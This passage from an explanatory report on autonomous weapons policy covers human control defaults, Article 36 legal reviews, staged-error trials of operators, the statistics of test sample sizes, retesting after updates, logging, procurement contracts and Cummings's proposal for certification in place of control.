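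Amoroso and Tamburrini's model deals with that problem through a strict default. A human chooses the target unless a specific rule permits something else, so a gap in the rules leads to more human control. But states must agree on each exception internationally, and any one of them can block consensus in the CCW. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of November's Review Conference. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye does not want the group's work to serve even as a step towards a binding instrument. Taken literally, the model would require a ship's crew to approve every shot until states agreed otherwise, and no navy would accept that.

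For now, a state can adopt the same default in its own orders and publish its exceptions. The state would then decide whether its own exceptions are justified, so it matters who has to prove what. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states tell one another which weapons they want to exempt and why. They also cite a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann for states to keep secure records of each engagement. A treaty body could request the records when there was enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack.

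A similar burden of proof could apply within armed forces. Anyone who wants less control would have to show, for each variable, why the setting allows it, and someone outside the mission's chain of command would decide. The permission could expire after a year and cover only the setting named in it. A navy with permission to use automatic fire against missiles in mid-ocean would have to apply again before using it in a strait with many ferries.

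## Testing whether the arrangement works

A navy that has to justify automatic fire to someone outside its chain of command needs evidence that the crew can stop a wrong shot, and the presence of an abort button is not enough. The law already requires most states to examine a new weapon before fielding it, and that examination is the natural place to start.

### The legal review under Article 36

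Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to determine whether using a new weapon would "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds the state. The duty covers acquisition as well as development, so a state that buys a weapon abroad must review it even if the seller's government has already done so. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that the reviewing state should reject a weapon whose use would be unlawful in all circumstances and attach conditions to one whose use would be unlawful only in some.

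More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites, fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. The real number may be higher, since a state can review a weapon without announcing it. The United States and Israel, which are not parties, also carry out reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it.

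Article 36 leaves each state to decide who carries out the review. Buchan reads it as allowing a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser to do this, provided they know the law and understand the technology well enough to follow the test results. He thinks commanders in the field may lack the expertise to review AI, since even its developers can't always explain its behaviour. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), which he quotes, calls for legal, military, health, technical and environmental experts. The review of a supervised weapon also needs a psychologist such as Hawley.

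The ICRC expects the reviewer to consider a weapon's "manner of use" as well as its surroundings. If an operator is expected to have ten seconds to veto a strike, the reviewer has to find out what operators can do in that time with the actual screen they will use. The same munition might pass for use in a desert with an operator who approves each strike, but fail for use in a town with an operator who can only veto. A useful review therefore gives a verdict and sets conditions on where the crew may use the weapon, how many people must watch it, what training they need and what they do if the link fails. Buchan similarly argues that reviews can help commanders learn how to use AI lawfully.

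### Staging the failures

Testers have to stage misidentifications to find out whether a tired operator notices that a supposed troop carrier is a truck full of families, because the manufacturer's data measure only how well its sensors recognise vehicles. They can feed recorded scenes into the crew's own consoles, or fly a weapon without its warhead over a training area, while the crew works a normal shift without knowing what will go wrong or when.

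The planted errors should resemble the errors the weapon itself makes, such as a mislabeled civilian vehicle, a friendly aircraft whose transponder isn't transmitting, or outdated coordinates. In some cases, the operator's camera should show nothing wrong and only a radio report should reveal the error, so that the trial also tests whether such reports reach the right console in time.

Testers should also cut the link at different moments, including the last seconds of an attack, and sometimes only slow it down. They can then check whether the weapon stops, returns or becomes harmless as programmed, and whether the crew realises what has happened. The Gettysburg's crew did not know that its IFF had failed. A crew that is similarly unaware of a dead link may order an abort and believe that the weapon has carried out the order.

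The trial should change the scene after the attack has begun, for example by having a bus pull up beside the tank or a soldier drop his rifle. If the arrangement relies on the ability to take back control, the operators should be busy with other work when this happens. The trial should run the whole abort sequence, from the observer's first radio call to the weapon turning away, because a quick reaction at the console doesn't help if the call took two minutes to arrive.

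When limits are set in advance, testing human control means testing an officer's judgement before the weapon is released. Testers can give twenty officers the same flawed mission file, such as one with four-hour-old pictures or a map that omits a new road, and count how many ask for fresh pictures, shorten the search or refuse to launch. The boundary, the timer and the cap on strikes need separate technical tests.

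Every supervised trial also needs a comparison run in which the weapon works alone. If the weapon makes just as many wrong strikes with an operator as without one, the operator's supervision isn't preventing them.

States argued in September 2026 about how realistic tests must be. According to the United Nations transcript, Mexico wanted test conditions to reflect the unpredictability of combat, and Australia wanted the word "realistic" restored before "simulations". The United Kingdom answered that simulations may be unnecessary if a state can establish a weapon's performance by other means. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security objected to deleting "variable" before "environments", because the deletion would allow tests in a narrow range of settings unlike those of actual use. Their objection is the most practical of these, since a simulation can look real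 and still omit features of the places where the weapon will be used.

### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation | What a poor result may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | Planted errors stopped in time, divided by all planted errors | Overload, automation bias or a poor display |
| Time to intervene | From the first sign of the problem until the weapon obeys | Late alerts, slow authorisation or a slow link |
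| Sound strikes blocked | Sound strikes stopped, divided by all sound strikes proposed | Distrust or unclear images |
| Late aborts | Abort orders sent after the last abort point, divided by all abort orders for planted errors | Too little warning before the strike |

Suppose a crew faces 30 planted errors. It stops 21 in time (70%), orders an abort too late in four cases and misses five. It therefore notices 25 errors (83%), but 16% of its abort orders come too late. Training people to recognise trucks could help with the five missed errors. To avoid the four late aborts, the crew needs an earlier alert or a weapon that circles longer before it dives.

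None of these measures means much alone. An operator who vetoes everything catches every error but also blocks every sound strike. Average intervention times can also mislead. If the crew has 50 seconds and takes 40 on average, many interventions may still come too late, so testers should report the time within which the crew completes 95% of them. Testers should count an error that nobody noticed as a missed deadline, because it has no intervention time and leaving it out would make an inattentive crew look fast.

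### How many trials are enough

A weapon that fails in 1% of trials has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure (0.99 to the power of 300). A clean record over 300 trials is therefore good evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the failure rate is below 1%. It doesn't show that the rate is much lower, because a weapon that fails in 0.5% of trials would still produce a clean record 22% of the time.

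If testers see no failures in *n* trials, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

| Result | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| No failures in 300 trials | 1% |
| One failure in 300 trials | 1.6% |
| No failures in 3,000 trials | 0.1% |

The uncertainty about operators is larger because trials with people are smaller. If a crew catches 21 of 30 planted errors, its measured rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 85%. Catching 210 of 300 would narrow the interval to about 64% to 75%.

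Realistic trials also take time, because errors in them should be about as rare as in service. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, operators must check 3,000 proposals to see 30 errors. At four proposals a minute, this takes 12.5 hours, or 75 minutes each for ten operators. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, it takes 125 hours.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is often untrue. If ten operators each face 30 planted errors, the 300 results are partly repeated measurements of the same ten people. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one operator's results, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, making the 300 results equivalent to about 77 independent ones. Weapon tests have the same problem, because 300 flights over one range in one dry week mostly test a single set of conditions.

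### Why results from one setting do not carry over

Suppose 24 of the 30 planted errors were easy to catch, such as a bus alone in open ground, and six were hard, such as a canvas-covered truck among troop carriers. A crew that catches 80% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones will catch 21 on average, or 70%. In a town where 80% of the errors are hard, the same crew, with the same skill and equipment, will catch only 40% on average.

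Those usually change as well, because proposals arrive faster, the crew has slept less and the enemy looks for whatever the tests missed. If testers report a separate result for each type of error and setting, planners can work out a new average for a new place. But testers can't report a result for an error nobody thought to plant. Any permission to use the weapon should therefore list the conditions of the trials, and a commander who wants to go beyond them should ask for new trials.

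### Retesting after software updates

The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if a software change affects how it selects or engages targets. In the UN talks, states disagreed about how large the change must be. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS referred to modifications with a "significant impact" on those functions or on the weapon's expected effects. In September, the United Kingdom preferred "material", which it called more familiar in legal reviews, while Mexico shared Belgium's concerns about "substantial".

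Whichever word states choose, someone has to decide whether an update is important enough to test, and often nobody can know that before testing it. It is safer to run every new version through the same library of recorded scenes and compare its choices with the old version's. Computers can do this quickly and cheaply. The testers should withhold some scenes from the developer, who might otherwise tune the software to pass.

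Trials with crews cost more, and armed forces will want to skip them if the targeting software hasn't changed. But a new layout or more frequent alerts can affect how many errors an operator catches, even if the weapon selects targets as before. The draft's wording could easily fail to cover such an update. An update that improves the weapon can also make old results useless. If it removes all the easy errors in the example above, the weapon makes fewer wrong strikes, but the crew's catch rate falls from 70% to 30% because only the harder errors remain.

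### Records and investigations

Trials can't cover everything that happens in a war, so armed forces also need records from actual use. The final report of the 2026 REAIM conference on military AI recommends that militaries document how they make decisions when they use automated weapons, according to heise's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Geneva, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute proposed asking states to keep "operational logs" detailed enough to reconstruct how a weapon functioned.

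Such a log would need to record the software version, the target profile and limits, the name of whoever approved the release, the sensor readings and the state of the link. It should also preserve what the operator's screen showed, because investigators can't fairly judge an operator by information that never appeared there. The log should include routine engagements and vetoes too, to supply the counts missing from the Patriot record.

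The log data of a munition that destroys itself on its target is lost unless the munition transmits it first. A weapon operating without a link can't transmit, so the arrangement with the least human involvement after release may also leave the least evidence. Another drone can film the strike, and the launch unit can keep a copy of the software and settings, but neither shows exactly what the weapon's sensors registered.

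After a wrong strike, investigators should first find out whether other weapons have the same flaw. Until they know, commanders have good reason to restrict every weapon with that software version. To judge the operator, investigators could show the same screen to twenty other operators without revealing the outcome, which would guard against the hindsight bias that Hawley describes. If fifteen of them also approve the strike, the display or the training is probably more to blame than the individual. Testers can then add the case to their library of scenes.

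### Writing control into the contract

An army needs access and data to run these tests, and its power to obtain both is greatest before it buys. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that states set explicit, testable requirements before inviting bids. States should turn general principles into acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test protocols, and should be able to check suppliers' claims independently.

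Testers cannot measure compliance with a contract that requires only "effective human control". The contract could instead require the weapon to turn away within eight seconds of receiving an abort order in at least 95% of trials, under jamming of a stated strength. Requirements for the crew are harder to write because the supplier designs the screen while the army trains the people who use it. The contract should specify who provides the operators for the acceptance trial and how much training they receive. Otherwise, the supplier and the army will blame each other for a poor result.

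Buying an AI system rarely ends at delivery, since the phases of procurement often overlap and repeat, as Goussac and Boulanin point out. The buyer therefore needs a continuing right to inspect logs, test each update with its own test scenes and refuse a version that fails. Suppliers may resist on commercial grounds, and armed forces under pressure to buy quickly may not insist. Goussac and Boulanin argue that faster procurement can still include these checks if states design it that way. However, they found it difficult to establish how the states they examined put their commitments into practice.

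### Certification instead of control

Supervising a weapon might seem pointless if tests could show that it makes fewer mistakes than people do. M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot whose experiments on supervising missiles and drones appear above, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) for "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. She thinks people under time pressure often make too many mistakes for their control to mean much. In 1994, American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

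Cummings wants certification at two levels. People would certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions, and rigorous tests would have to show that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than humans in similar circumstances. Industry and the armed forces would both bear the burden of proof, and American manufacturers would lose their protection from liability for battlefield accidents. If a weapon passed, she argues, it could be more ethical to launch it than to rely on a person. It might one day detect a child in the last seconds of an attack and divert itself faster than any operator could.

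Cummings's best example of a weapon that already meets the standard is the Tomahawk, used against fixed and well-mapped targets. People choose those targets individually, so the missile's record is weak evidence of how well a munition that finds its own targets would perform. Cummings wanted humans to keep control over attacks on moving or unexpected targets, because computer vision was unreliable and engineers did not know how to test it for possible errors. Computer vision has improved since 2019, but showing that a weapon makes fewer errors than people still takes many trials. If people strike the wrong target in 1% of cases and a weapon does so in 0.5%, testers need about 4,700 independent trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

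The ICRC's legal position conflicts with her proposal, although the ICRC doesn't discuss it. The ICRC holds that weapons reviews cannot replace limits on use, and that technical safeguards do not in themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. That duty concerns a particular attack, and a certificate issued beforehand cannot reflect new information, such as a scout's report after launch.

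Certification is more convincing as support for pre-set limits than as a replacement for control. The tests establish the conditions in which the weapon performs well, but an officer still has to confirm that the search area meets those conditions and will continue to until the search ends.
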